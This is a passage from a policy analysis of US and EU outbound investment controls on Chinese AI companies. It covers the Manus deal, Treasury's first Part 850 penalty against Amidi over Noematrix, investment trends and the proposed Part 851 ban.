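Chinese commentary has tried to limit the alarm. Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition is not a prohibition on AI companies going abroad* presents the deal as unusual, partly because Manus would have passed entirely into foreign ownership. By this reasoning, an agent company that opened an office in Singapore and sold subscriptions in Europe would have no reason to worry.

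China's restrictions went beyond the order. When Manus announced its separation in August, Reuters described China as tightening its scrutiny of American investment in start-ups. Morgan Lewis warns that the security review may also cover a minority stake if it brings "material influence" over a company's staff, finances, technology or operations. That could include an investor with a board seat, such as Benchmark in 2025.

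China's securities regulator is also treating "red chip" structures more strictly, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026). In these structures, a holding company abroad, often in the Cayman Islands, owns a business in China and can sell shares to foreigners or list in Hong Kong. Foreign venture funds rely on these holding companies for a familiar legal system and a way to sell their stakes later. If founders can't easily set them up, American funds have less reason to invest, even where the Treasury permits it. China is also supervising outbound investment more closely, which makes it harder to move the business itself abroad.

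These limits make relocation a less reliable way to comply with Part 850. A contract that requires the engineers to move to Singapore may satisfy an American investor's lawyers, but it also gives Chinese officials evidence that the company is taking technology out of the country. The investor may then be unable to sell its shares.

Morgan Lewis adds that American regulators might take China's power to block a relocated company's sale as proof that the company is still Chinese. Part 850 does not support that conclusion, because its tests concern where a company is and who owns it. The proposed rule (Part 851) would use a test based on where a company carries on its main business. Rhodium Group thinks this test is meant to prevent a "Manus 2.0", but a company that had really moved its staff might still pass it.

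Founders who want American investors could instead leave China before starting a company. If their engineers write the first code in Singapore or San Francisco, there is no Beijing company to dissolve and no Chinese project for the NDRC to claim, at least on the Chambers reading. China would lose the know-how sooner, and to prevent that, its officials would have to stop individual researchers from emigrating rather than block a sale.

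## The first penalty and the rule's record so far

The Treasury questioned Benchmark about Manus within weeks of that deal, but the first investor it penalized under Part 850 was Amidi, LLC, over a much smaller investment. Amidi is an American company that owns Plug and Play Tech Center, a Silicon Valley start-up accelerator. It is also the parent of a Chinese fund that put about $92,478 into Noematrix, a private Shanghai company that develops AI for robots, on 19 April 2025. Amidi did not report the investment. The Treasury fined it $200,000 in July 2026 and announced the penalty on 7 October, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026).

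### Why Amidi had to report the deal

If an American company would have to report a deal it made itself, it must also report the same deal when a foreign entity it controls makes it. This requirement applied even though the buyer was Chinese.

In its statement, reprinted in *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026), the Treasury does not identify which of the rule's AI tests Noematrix met. Noematrix probably met the test based on intended use. Part 850 requires notice if a company develops an AI system that it intends for controlling robots, regardless of how much computation the training took. *美國財政部開首筆對中AI投資罰單 投資人未申報遭罰* (方, 2026) describes Noematrix's products as models and software that let robots understand their surroundings and carry out physical tasks in logistics, household service and food processing.

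The Treasury treated the deal as notifiable, which implies that it found no grounds for a ban, such as a military purpose, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations or a place on the Entity List. The Treasury describes notifiable activities as ones that "may contribute" to the threat to national security, and prohibited ones as posing a "particularly acute" threat. Amidi's fund was free to buy the shares. As 方 notes, the penalty was for failing to report the purchase, and the Treasury did not accuse Noematrix of wrongdoing.

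If the purchase closed on 19 April, the notice was due by 19 May. By then specialists knew the Treasury was looking for unreported deals. Two days before the deadline, *Outbound enforcement has started; Treasury contacting U.S. investors* (2025) described multiple reports of officials asking venture capital and private equity firms about investments the rule might cover.

The Treasury said it found the Noematrix deal through "regular and ongoing compliance and market monitoring efforts". Its *Outbound Investment Security Program Enforcement Overview and Guidance* (2025) lists its sources of information as other government agencies, public information, tips and investors' own filings. The Treasury has not said which of these led to Amidi. A direct purchase by a fund with a well-known parent is probably one of the easier deals to find, since Chinese registration records name many companies'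 shareholders and start-ups often announce their investors. An American limited partner in a foreign fund may not appear in either place. The case is therefore weak evidence of how well the Treasury can find deals that investors try to hide.

### The size of the fine

The Treasury imposes civil penalties under the emergency-powers law behind Part 850. The maximum is a fixed amount or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. The Treasury's *Notice on Penalty Inflation Adjustments for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) put the fixed amount at $377,700 until 14 January 2026. In November 2026, the program's web page listed no newer figure.

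The maximum penalty is $377,700 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. Twice Amidi's investment would be $184,956, so the fixed amount applied, and the Treasury charged about 53 percent of it. For any deal above $188,850, the maximum is twice the deal's value. An investor who fails to report a $50 million purchase could owe up to $100 million, even if the purchase was legal.

Willful violations can also be crimes, punishable by fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison, according to the penalty section of Part 850 as reproduced by CustomsMobile. Nothing in the Treasury's statement suggests that it considered Amidi's failure willful.

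Under the enforcement guidance, officials setting a fine may weigh the harm to national security, whether the investor was careless or acted on purpose, how senior the people involved were, how long the investor knew about the problem, and whether it cooperated. They also expect more from an investor with lawyers and compliance staff. But 方 reports that the Treasury has not explained how it arrived at the $200,000 fine. Amidi may have overlooked the rule, or decided in good faith that it didn't cover Noematrix, and other investors would want to know which.

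Investors would also want to know how much reporting their own violations would reduce a penalty. The guidance strongly encourages them to do so and treats timely disclosure as a reason for leniency. A disclosure generally does not count as voluntary if someone else has already told the government. The Treasury says it identified this deal itself, so $200,000 may be roughly what a small investor pays when it does not come forward first, but one case cannot show how much less it would have paid if it had.

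The Treasury can force an investor to give up shares only if the deal was prohibited, so Amidi's fund can keep its stake in Noematrix and go on helping the company. The fine was more than twice the investment, which is a strong reason to file next time. It may also persuade some investors to avoid Chinese AI altogether. A large fund can afford to have lawyers examine a $50 million deal, but for an accelerator that makes many small investments, finding out what each company's software is for and how much computation its training took could cost a good part of the amount invested.

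### What an accelerator passes on

An accelerator typically takes in a group of young companies for a few months, assigns them mentors and introduces them to investors and customers, often in return for a small stake. Companies join mainly for the help, because the money rarely lasts long.

That was probably true of the money in this case. Wang reports in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that Chinese start-ups in embodied AI, which controls robots and other machines, raised about $7 billion in 610 rounds in the first nine months of 2025. The average round was therefore more than $11 million, and the Amidi fund invested less than 1 percent of that. If the executive order was right about intangible benefits, those benefits should have been worth much more to Noematrix than the cash.

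Introductions to customers may also be more technically valuable in robotics than in most of AI. A chatbot developer can download much of its training text, but a robot learns to pack boxes partly from recordings of robots packing boxes, which a warehouse owner can supply if they let the robots work there.

The Treasury has not said whether Noematrix received any of this help. The fund's investment in Noematrix and Amidi's ownership of Plug and Play do not prove that the company joined an accelerator program. If it did get advice, the advice may have come from the fund's staff in China, who had their own contacts. Part 850 applied because an American company controlled the fund. HongShan could have taken shares in Noematrix and given it similar advice without notifying the Treasury.

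A timely notice would have given officials a little more information. Under Part 850, investors must report the commercial reason for a deal, its value, and the shares, votes and board seats they hold afterwards. Officials can then ask further questions, which the investor must answer. They could have asked Amidi what Plug and Play planned to do for Noematrix. But the rule does not require investors to list mentors or introductions, and they must update a notice only to add missing information or correct mistakes, not to report help they give later.

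Both the notice and the penalty can also come after a company has received advice. If a company starts a three-month program on the day the fund buys its shares, a third of the program is over before the notice is due. In Amidi's case, the penalty came fifteen months after the investment, long after Noematrix could have used any advice it received in the spring of 2025. Noematrix pays no part of the fine. If Plug and Play had mentored the company without taking shares, Amidi would have had nothing to report.

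### About a hundred notices

In its October 2026 proposal, the US Treasury said it had received about 100 notifications in the program's first 21 months, or about five a month. They came from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks, individual investors and entrepreneurs. These groups differ greatly in how much they help a company.

The Treasury did not say how many notices came from each group. It also combined AI with semiconductors and left out the amounts invested, the names of the Chinese companies, the number of late notices and the tests the companies met. Its program page, which carries the rule, the enforcement guidance and a filing link, has no statistics either. A yearly total for AI, with the sum invested, would expose few individual notices, which investors have good reason to want kept confidential.

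A hundred notices in 21 months average 57 a year, the same rate as the 401 American deals in Chinese AI that CSET counted from 2015 to 2021. The match is coincidental and does not show that Americans went on investing as before, because the notices include semiconductor deals and several investors in one round may each have to file. The notices also leave out prohibited deals that Americans gave up and investments in AI companies that the rule does not cover.

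The total looks surprisingly high compared with the number of foreign-backed venture deals in Chinese AI. *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026) reports 1,013 venture deals in the sector in 2025, based on PitchBook data. Fewer than 3 percent, or about 30 at most, had a foreign investor of any nationality. The notices also cover semiconductors and investments outside venture capital, which may explain much of the difference. Another possible reason is that databases count a fund like Amidi's as Chinese, while Part 850 applies to the American company that controls it. If so, the reporting duty could help the government find investments that ordinary market data miss.

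The notices can't show how many investors obey the rule, because nobody knows how many deals should have been reported. A single penalty can't show this either, since the Treasury can find a violation and decide not to penalize it. The Treasury may look for violations more thoroughly in future. The COINS Act authorized $150 million a year for the program in fiscal 2026 and 2027, including money for more staff, according to Seward & Kissel's *Congress Passes Expanded Outbound Investment Controls and Broader Sanctions Authorities*.

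### Money before and after January 2025

American investors had mostly withdrawn from Chinese start-ups before Part 850 took effect. Park's *Last Year, US Venture Investment in China Plummeted to One-Quarter* cites figures from Rhodium Group and the National Committee on US-China Relations that cover start-ups of all kinds. American venture investment peaked at $17.4 billion in 2018 and fell below $4 billion in 2019, four years before Biden signed his order. The two groups attributed the drop to a cooler market for Chinese technology as well as political uncertainty.

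China's own policies then made the country less attractive to foreign investors. Wang describes how regulators fined Alibaba a record $2.8 billion in 2021, pursued other internet companies, and forced the taxi app DiDi to leave the New York Stock Exchange. Chinese companies also risked removal from US exchanges under an American law, because of a dispute over auditing. Foreign funds had counted on New York listings to sell their stakes. By early 2025, funds that raise money in dollars accounted for barely 1 percent of Chinese venture fundraising, down from nearly 14 percent in 2021.

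Part 850 probably contributed to this before it took effect. According to Wang, many international firms split off their Chinese businesses, reduced them or left because they expected the restrictions. A comparison of 2024 with 2025 would miss these departures and understate the rule's effect. Counting every departure since August 2023 would overstate it, because Sequoia announced its separation from its China arm before the order and some firms would have left anyway.

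Investors' general caution also had an effect. S&P Global (2025) found that nine funds focused on mainland China raised only $350 million in the first half of 2025, compared with $24.88 billion in all of 2024. It cited trade tensions, slower Chinese growth and better prospects in neighboring markets.

*China's tech VC squeeze widens* (China Innovation Watch, 2025) reports that Chinese technology start-ups raised $6.9 billion in the rule's first three months, 45 percent less than a year earlier, and that American investors supplied under 2 percent of it. An American withdrawal could explain the whole drop of about $5.6 billion only if Americans had supplied nearly half of the money in early 2024, which is hard to believe after the decline of the previous six years. Most of the drop must have come from investors on whom Part 850 imposes no duties.

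For AI alone, foreign participation rose after the rule took effect. The last column below multiplies the first two figures from Tng and George.

| Period | Venture deals in Chinese AI | Share of value in deals with a foreign investor | Value of those deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $7.8 billion | 3.7% | $0.3 billion |
| 2025 | $10.5 billion | 7.1% | $0.7 billion |
| 2026, to 12 April | $9.1 billion | 21.6% | $2.0 billion |

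These figures include investors from Singapore, the Gulf and everywhere else outside China, so they do not show that Americans came back. Like CSET's figures, they also count the whole of each round, so one large deal can change the result. Rokid, a maker of smart glasses, raised $2 billion in January 2026, about 22 percent of the year's total. If Rokid had even one small foreign investor, that round would account for the entire share.

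The classification of investors is also uncertain. Tng and George put the foreign share at 9 to 10 percent at its peak, between 2018 and 2021. CSET found that deals with an American investor made up 37 percent of the money raised from 2015 to 2021. Differences in the years and deals counted can hardly explain such a gap, so the two databases probably classify different investors as foreign. They may well differ on the Chinese offices of American firms.

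A better test of the rule would compare American investment in Chinese AI and semiconductors with American investment in Chinese industries that Part 850 does not cover, such as consumer goods. Suppose the first fell by 60 percent after the order and the second by 50 percent. Trade tensions and China's slower growth would more likely explain most of the decline, and the rule could account for only the remaining ten points. Even that estimate would be unreliable with so few deals, and AI may have become more attractive to investors over the same period for reasons unrelated to the rule.

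### Replacing the investor

Chinese AI companies as a group did not run short of money. State-owned capital supplied 82 percent of the new money that limited partners committed to Chinese funds in 2024, Wang reports, and in January 2025 the government created a fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) for AI start-ups, with robotics among its priorities. Liao (2026) reports in *China robot capital surges past US in global VC boom* that Chinese investment in robotics had passed the American level by the summer of 2026. Wang concludes that the American rule may slow Chinese AI a little but is unlikely to change the outcome, because Chinese AI is not held back by a lack of funding.

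However, the replacement money often comes with harsher terms. More than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private equity deals include a redemption clause, which requires the company to buy back the investor's shares with interest if it misses a target, such as a date for going public. In about two-thirds of cases, the founder is personally liable. Local governments may also require the company to invest in their area. A founder who has lost an American investor may therefore raise the same amount but be less able to spend three years on a difficult research problem, an effect that does not appear in funding totals.

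The investment totals are even less useful for measuring know-how transfer. American venture capitalists have cut their investments in Chinese start-ups, but many still spend weeks in the country meeting founders, according to The Information's *Founders Fund, Khosla Ventures Visit China as Country's AI Prowess Rises*. An investor on such a trip may advise a founder or may be there to learn, and the totals record neither.

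A large investment can also make these totals overstate how much know-how is transferred. If a foreign asset manager buys $200 million of shares and never speaks to the founder, the totals rise by $200 million but the company learns nothing from the investor. Amidi's $92,478 would be too small to notice in any of these totals, even if Plug and Play had introduced Noematrix to its best customer.

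## The October 2026 proposal to ban investment in any Chinese AI developer

On 22 October 2026, the Treasury proposed a rule, Part 851, that would ban Americans from investing in almost any private Chinese company that develops AI, regardless of what the AI does or how little computation was used to train it. About two weeks earlier, the Treasury had announced a fine against Amidi for not reporting an investment that the current rule, Part 850, allowed but Part 851 would ban. The Treasury is accepting comments until 7 December, and Part 850 stays in force until a final rule replaces it.

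### What Congress fixed and what it left to the Treasury

President Trump signed the COINS Act on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defense bill. According to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026), the act largely adopts the bans and notice requirements of Part 850 and adds countries and industries. None of this takes effect until the Treasury issues new regulations. Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) reports that the Treasury reminded investors to keep following the existing rule.

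The Act strengthened the program's legal basis by giving the Treasury what the law firm O'Melveny calls express authority to regulate outbound investment. Biden had created the program by executive order under emergency powers, so a later president could have ended it with another order.

In the Act, Congress named Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia as well as China, Hong Kong and Macau, and it included Venezuela for as long as Nicolás Maduro's regime governs it. *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (Stan, 2026) reports that Venezuela does not meet the draft's definition today, according to the Treasury's fact sheet. The longer list makes little difference to AI investors, since American venture funds have done far more business in China than in any of the other countries.

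Congress also named five industries: semiconductors, AI, quantum technology, supercomputing and hypersonic systems. The Treasury Secretary may add others after consulting congressional committees and taking public comments, according to the Treasury's announcement, *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (Newsroom America, 2026). Secretary Scott Bessent used this power to propose adding biotechnology.

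Within each industry, the Act distinguishes technologies that investors must report from technologies in which they may not invest, and lets the Treasury set the technical parameters for both. Congress therefore let the Treasury keep, change or replace the compute thresholds, so the flat ban on AI investment is the Treasury's own choice.

The types of deal covered changed much less than the industries. According to Covington (2025), the Act covers purchases of equity, certain loans, joint ventures and new operations abroad, much as Part 850 does. Under Part 850, investors have to decide for themselves whether a deal is legal. Latham & Watkins' *Congress Enacts Changes to Outbound Investment Security Program* (2025) reports that the Treasury must now set up a process for giving them confidential feedback on proposed investments.

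The law firm Pillsbury notes that Congress gave the Treasury 450 days to issue the regulations, which makes the deadline 13 March 2027. That leaves the Treasury 96 days after the comment period ends to read and answer the comments and finish the text.

### The two rules compared

For AI, the main differences are these.

| | Part 850, in force | Part 851, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI developers | Ban, notice or no duty, depending on purpose, training compute and some US blacklists | Ban |
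| Companies that count as Chinese | Those with their headquarters, registration or principal place of business in China, or at least half in Chinese ownership | Also those under Chinese "control or direction", with a wider test of principal place of business |
| Company on the Pentagon's 1260H list | No effect by itself | Turns a notifiable deal into a prohibited one |
| American executives at foreign companies | Must stay out of prohibited deals | Must also report notifiable deals they direct |
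| Smallest deal covered | No general minimum | Above $50,000 |
| Shares on a stock exchange | Excepted | Excepted |

The proposal calls AI systems "super intelligence systems", or SI systems. The term covers ordinary software, although "superintelligence" usually means an AI far more capable than any person. Stan reports that the Treasury took the name from an executive order of 29 September 2026, in which Trump renamed AI.

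WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) calls the AI ban significantly more restrictive than the current rule. *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions*, by the law firm Wiley, describes the changes to the covered technologies and countries as modest overall, but lists AI among the most significant. The AI change seems more than modest, because the proposal would extend the ban to investments in developers that Part 850 does not even require investors to report.

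The new tests for deciding which companies are Chinese could matter as much as the ban. Rhodium Group explains that the proposal covers any company whose managers must answer to the Chinese state, a Chinese business or even one Chinese citizen or permanent resident, whether through voting shares, a contract or some other arrangement. For example, a Chinese citizen might start an AI company in Singapore, sell 80 percent of it to European and Gulf investors, and stay on as chief executive. That company would not usually count as Chinese under Part 850, but it might under the proposed test because a Chinese citizen runs it.

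That would undercut the safest option for founders after Manus, which was to leave China before writing any code. Beijing would have no Chinese project to reclaim, but Washington might still treat the company as Chinese because of the founder's citizenship. The wider principal-place-of-business test is less of an obstacle to these founders because it depends on where a company mainly operates.

The 1260H list is the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. The Pentagon revised it on 8 June 2026, adding 65 entities, according to Ripon Advance's *SEC must restrict access to U.S. capital markets by Chinese military companies* (2026). Under the proposal, a notifiable deal becomes prohibited if the company, an affiliate or a subsidiary is on the list. This rule would make no difference to investment in AI developers, because the proposal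 would already prohibit all of it. It would affect deals in hardware that the proposal makes notifiable, such as the interconnects that link the processors in a supercomputer.

The new duty on American executives has a similar limit. They would have to notify the Treasury personally of any notifiable deal they "knowingly" direct while working at a foreign company. An American partner at a fund in Singapore would have to report a purchase she directed of a stake in a Chinese chip-testing company. An AI deal would be prohibited, so she would have to stay out of it. At present she may approve a notifiable investment in an AI developer without telling the Treasury.

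The $50,000 floor is a concession. In 2024 the Treasury refused a general exception for small stakes because even a minor shareholder can give a young company valuable help. Wiseman and Tang report that the proposal would also exempt many financial investments, including stock purchases. Americans could therefore still buy Zhipu's shares in Hong Kong when they could no longer invest in a five-person start-up in Shenzhen.

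Investors could keep their existing stakes because, as Wiley notes, the proposed rules are not retroactive. The US Treasury says Part 850 would continue to govern deals made while it applied. A fund that reported a stake in a Beijing developer in 2025 could keep its shares and any board seat, but could not normally buy more in the next private round. Americans can still make investments that Part 850 allows until the new rule takes effect, so the proposal may lead some of them to invest sooner.

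### A chatbot maker, a robot maker and a retailer

Rhodium Group says the proposed definition of an SI system covers "anything that runs on a model", including agent software, humanoid and industrial robots, autonomous vehicles and drones.

Part 850 defines an AI system broadly, covering machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, as well as software and hardware that rely on them even in part (WilmerHale, 2024). This breadth causes little trouble today because an investor has duties only if the system also meets a test of purpose or compute. Part 851 would remove those tests, leaving only the definition to separate sensitive companies from harmless ones.

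The proposal would ban an American from buying shares in, for example, a hypothetical Chengdu start-up that trains a small chatbot, using 10^21 operations, to help children practice English. The American can currently buy those shares without telling the Treasury, because 10^21 operations is 1 percent of the notice threshold, as long as the chatbot has no purpose that Part 850 lists. The ban would also cover larger developers such as Moonshot. Based only on the compute used to train its Kimi K2 model, investing in Moonshot required just a notice. Investors in ByteDance would see no change, since current rules already ban new purchases of its private shares because of its training compute.

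The ban would still cover the Chengdu company if it built its chatbot on another developer's model, because "anything that runs on a model" includes a product that sends questions to Alibaba's or Anthropic's servers. Benchmark's lawyers argued that Manus was such a product, but that argument would fail under this definition.

Noematrix, the Shanghai company in the Amidi case, is an example of how the proposal would affect a robot maker. Its software controls robots, which appears to be why Part 850 required a notice. Part 851 would make the same investment illegal, and at $92,478 it would be too large for the $50,000 exemption. The Treasury could then fine Amidi and force its fund to sell the shares.

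The definition could also cover robot makers that develop no AI themselves. Rhodium Group notes that Part 850 never defined "control of robotic systems", which left investors unsure about many machines. The proposal removes that doubt by naming robots as SI systems. Under the proposal, a manufacturer that designs a warehouse arm to run a vision model bought from a supplier is arguably developing an SI system. The same could be true of a maker of robot vacuum cleaners.

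The retailer is the hardest case. Suppose a clothing company in Hangzhou fine-tunes Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B to recommend outfits and answer questions about returns. Under Part 850, an investor would face the same question about fine-tuning as Benchmark did with Manus. The exception for internal use might not apply, because customers use the tool even though the company does not sell it. But at worst the investor would probably only have to file a notice, because training Qwen-2.5 72B took less than 10^25 operations.

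Under Part 851, the same doubts could determine whether Americans may own part of the company. The retailer would probably be exempt if the final rule keeps the internal-use exception and the Treasury interprets it broadly. Otherwise, a fund that invests in the retailer for its clothing business could break the law because of the retailer's shopping assistant.

The government has since addressed this problem in a different rule. On 15 November the Commerce Department restricted the use of advanced American chips through data centers abroad. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, says that officials wrote the rule "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The department's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, exempts commercial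 recommender systems, such as those of online retailers and social media companies, because they "do not pose the same national security threat". The Treasury could add a similar exemption to Part 851. That exemption would cover the recommendations but perhaps not the questions about returns.

### Why the Treasury and its supporters want a wider rule

Bessent said the aim was to prevent adversaries "from using U.S. investment to develop critical technologies" that threaten national security. The US Treasury's proposal also cites Congress's finding that some American investments in technology with both civilian and military uses benefit foreign armed forces, surveillance and human rights abuses. Congress wanted to stop countries of concern from "exploiting U.S. capital".

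The proposal puts more weight on money than Biden's order did. It mentions the intangible benefits that come with investment mainly when it recounts the history of the program. But its exceptions still follow the older theory that those benefits are the danger. They let Americans buy new shares from a listed AI developer, which can spend the proceeds on chips. The Treasury would have little reason to allow this if capital itself were the danger.

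Rhodium Group explains the flat ban by saying that AI changes too fast for one benchmark, but there are other arguments for it. A company's purpose can change after an American has invested. For example, a developer of warehouse robots can win a military contract in its third year, and under Part 850 an investor who made a proper inquiry at the start may keep the shares and continue helping the company. Under a ban on all developers, nobody has to predict such changes. Companies also have no reason to understate their training compute, and investors do not have to estimate it.

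Members of Congress have mostly stressed reasons other than know-how transfer. Representative John Moolenaar, who now chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the proposal the next day. His statement, in the Select Committee's *New Biotech Investment Rules Help Stop CCP Takeover of Medicine Supply Chains* (2026), was about biotechnology and did not discuss the AI ban. He praised the coalition behind the COINS Act for working to "stop the flow of American dollars" into sensitive Chinese industries, and complained that American companies were helping China's biotech industry while laboratories at home stood empty. These arguments are about capital and American jobs, and neither depends on investors passing on know-how.

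In July Moolenaar had joined Senator Rick Scott in asking the Securities and Exchange Commission to limit Chinese military companies' access to American capital markets. Part 851 would do little to limit the money these companies raise on exchanges, so it would address only part of his concern. Rhodium Group credits his committee with setting the COINS Act in motion, and the committee will probably keep pressing the Treasury about listed companies.

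Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies saw another benefit, telling Wiseman and Tang that the proposal signals that Washington is tracking where American capital goes and what it helps to build. This warning could keep some investors away from China before anyone enforces the rule. But a ban is poorly suited to tracking investment, because investors don't file notices of prohibited deals.

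### The objections

The Treasury normally answers comments when it publishes a final rule. The comment period is still open in early December, so the Treasury's replies to the main objections here come from the proposal and from its reasoning in 2024.

The easiest complaint to support is that the ban is too broad. Almost every software company now uses or adapts an AI model, so a ban on "any" AI system could become a ban on investing in Chinese technology generally. Jason Chipman of WilmerHale told Wiseman and Tang that investors would need more substantial compliance programs. Investors would no longer need to estimate training compute, but they would have to check for AI in companies not thought of as AI developers, such as the retailer in Hangzhou.

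The confidential feedback process partly solves this problem, because an investor unsure about the shopping assistant could ask the Treasury before buying. The feedback is more useful if it comes quickly, since a company raising money may not wait two months for one shareholder. Requests for feedback also give officials more work. The Treasury rejected individual licenses in 2024 partly to avoid such work, and a vague definition could bring much of it back.

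The Treasury could have proposed a narrower rule that kept notices for ordinary AI developers and banned investment only in those with military ties, advanced models or a place on the 1260H list. That would have made the list useful for AI and kept the English tutor out of the ban. The counterargument is that a start-up may work for the military for years before the Pentagon finds out and lists it, and by then an American fund may have given it most of the help it needed.

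The ban would also leave Treasury officials with less information about who is investing in Chinese AI. When the US Treasury introduced notices in 2024, it expected them to reveal investment trends and inform later policy. The hundred or so notices since then have given officials details that market databases often lack. According to Stan, investors could no longer make an AI deal and just report it. The Treasury would then rely on tips, public records and its own monitoring, and anyone who ignored the ban would have a strong reason to hide their deals.

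Rhodium Group had expected the Treasury to start by requiring notice of biotechnology investments, so that officials could learn about the risks before banning much. The Treasury chose broad bans there too. For chips, the proposal would require notice of investments in the development or production of any chip it does not ban, including testing and assembly. Officials would therefore learn more about American investment in Chinese chips, but less about investment in Chinese AI.

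American investors would also lose information. A director of a Beijing developer sees its plans, hiring problems and sometimes unpublished results. Some of that may reach other Americans through conversation, although confidentiality duties limit it. Neither Part 850 nor the proposal stops investors from visiting Chinese laboratories, and anyone can read the prospectuses of Zhipu and MiniMax. But a founder has less reason to explain a failed training run to a visitor who can't invest.

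It is hard to know how useful this insight is. American investors and their offices in China had close contact with Chinese AI for years, yet DeepSeek's success still surprised the markets. However, none of these investors had a seat on DeepSeek's board. An American shareholder might have warned others about its progress, or might have kept quiet to profit from it.

Foreign rivals could take the deals that Americans would have to refuse. Rhodium Group raises this concern mainly about biotechnology, where European drug companies could license or buy Chinese discoveries while their American competitors could not. In AI, the deals would probably go to funds in Singapore and the Gulf, and to the Chinese state and corporate investors who already supply most of the money. American funds would then lose some profits, but the developers would not be short of cash.

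Those losses would be small at present, because there are few American deals for a ban to stop. This equally weakens the complaint about lost business and the claim that the ban would slow Chinese AI. The ban would have a larger effect if Americans were about to return, and the rising share of foreign money in early 2026 makes that possible.

The American government is responding to foreign competition by trying to get other governments to adopt similar rules. Part 850 already has an exception meant to encourage them to do so. Rhodium Group expects Washington to go further and press its trading partners, using the economic security clauses in recent trade agreements. This could work on allies that need American markets or protection. But they would have to accept a definition of AI that includes industrial robots, which some of them sell to China or build with Chinese partners.

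Rhodium Group also reports concern that the rules make US persons a liability. For example, a German carmaker whose head of strategy is American would have to exclude her from discussions about buying a stake in a Chinese developer of self-driving software. She could lead negotiations for a stake in a Chinese chip packager, but she would have to report the deal to the US government and would be personally at risk if she made a mistake. The company may find it simpler to give the job to someone who is not a US person.

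The Treasury partly intends this result. An American executive can pass on the same know-how whether she works for an American or a foreign investor. But the duty depends on whether she directs the deal, however much or little she could teach the Chinese company. If foreign firms respond by hiring fewer Americans for senior positions, the United States also loses people who could have told it what those firms were doing.

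A flat ban would also strain relations with Beijing. Rhodium Group describes the truce between Washington and Beijing as already shaky, with China building up its own restrictions on outbound investment. Beijing might respond to a ban by limiting what Chinese researchers may share with Americans, which would deprive the United States of know-how.

### More companies, but few new channels

The proposal mostly changes which companies the rule covers and leaves the types of deal much the same. It would therefore close no new channels for know-how to reach ByteDance, which American investors already had to avoid. A start-up covered for the first time would lose several channels at once, because an American fund that can't buy its shares gets no board seat and has little reason to help the founder find a head of engineering.

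The flat ban would still improve on Part 850 in one respect, because it would cover young companies almost as soon as they began developing anything. Part 850's compute thresholds mostly miss these companies, so if Part 851 limits know-how transfer more than Part 850 does, this is probably the reason.

The companies the proposal adds are also the least likely to pose a threat. For every company that becomes as important as Moonshot, there may be dozens that make English tutoring apps or shopping assistants, and neither American investors nor the Treasury can easily tell them apart in their first year. Banning investment in all of them makes sense if the few that become important gain a great deal from American help, but the evidence from before 2025 shows that this help was mostly with management and expansion abroad.

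The $50,000 floor weakens the improvement, because the smallest investments can come with the most help. Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley accelerator, put $20,000 into Airbnb in 2009 and gave its founders three months of intensive advice. An American accelerator could offer the same terms to an AI start-up in Shanghai without coming under Part 851, while a fund that bought $60,000 of shares and gave the founder no help would break the law. Licensing and consulting for cash would also stay largely outside the rule, as they do now.

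The chip rule of 15 November, by contrast, restricts data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and other countries under American arms embargoes, regardless of who owns the companies' shares. It does not limit know-how directly either, but engineers learn to train large models by running experiments, and a laboratory short of chips can run fewer of them. DeepSeek has billions of dollars from Tencent and CATL and does not need an American shareholder, so Part 851 would hardly affect it. Losing rented chips, however, could hurt it within months.

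## The European Union's review of outbound investment

The European Union has no law like Part 850. On 15 January 2025, two weeks after the American rule took effect, the European Commission instead asked the 27 member states to review their investors' activity abroad. *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2025/63* (2025) covers investments in AI, semiconductors and quantum technology since the start of 2021. Recommendations are not binding under EU law, so the text sets out what governments "should" do.

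The Commission also wanted the review to be "country-neutral" and named no target country. Governments may still start with riskier destinations, judging them partly by past behavior such as violations of the UN Charter. In principle, the review covers a French fund's stake in a San Francisco AI laboratory as well as its stake in a Shanghai one. This avoids a dispute between the EU and China, but it gives officials many more harmless deals to review.

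### Which deals the review covers

Like Part 850, the review covers takeovers, stakes that give the investor a real part in running a company, joint ventures and new subsidiaries. It also covers contracts that transfer intellectual property or "specific know-how" that a business abroad needs to operate. If a robotics company in Munich licensed its control software and training methods to a partner in Shenzhen without taking shares, the review could include the deal. Part 850 would generally not cover a similar license from an American company.

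For venture capital, the Commission adopted the theory in Biden's executive order almost word for word. Its review covers capital that comes with "intangible benefits" and gives examples that closely match the order's. The Commission also added a condition that the American rules lack: the investor must have expertise in one of the three technologies or have invested in companies that work on them. Part 850 treats an investor with no AI expertise the same as a former head of AI research if both buy the same shares in a private Chinese developer. The European condition distinguishes between them, which makes sense if the danger is the transfer of know-how. In practice it probably excludes few professional investors, because a single earlier investment in the field is enough to meet it.

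The Commission's review leaves out investors who have no control and only want a return. The US Treasury decides which investors to exempt mostly by whether the shares trade on an exchange, but the Commission looks at the investor's role. A Dutch pension fund that owns 3 percent of a private Beijing developer and takes no part in running it falls outside the review. A Swedish manufacturer that uses its stake in a listed developer to start a joint research project presumably falls inside it. The European test fits the theory better, but officials will find it harder to apply, since an investor can describe itself as passive while talking to the founder every week.

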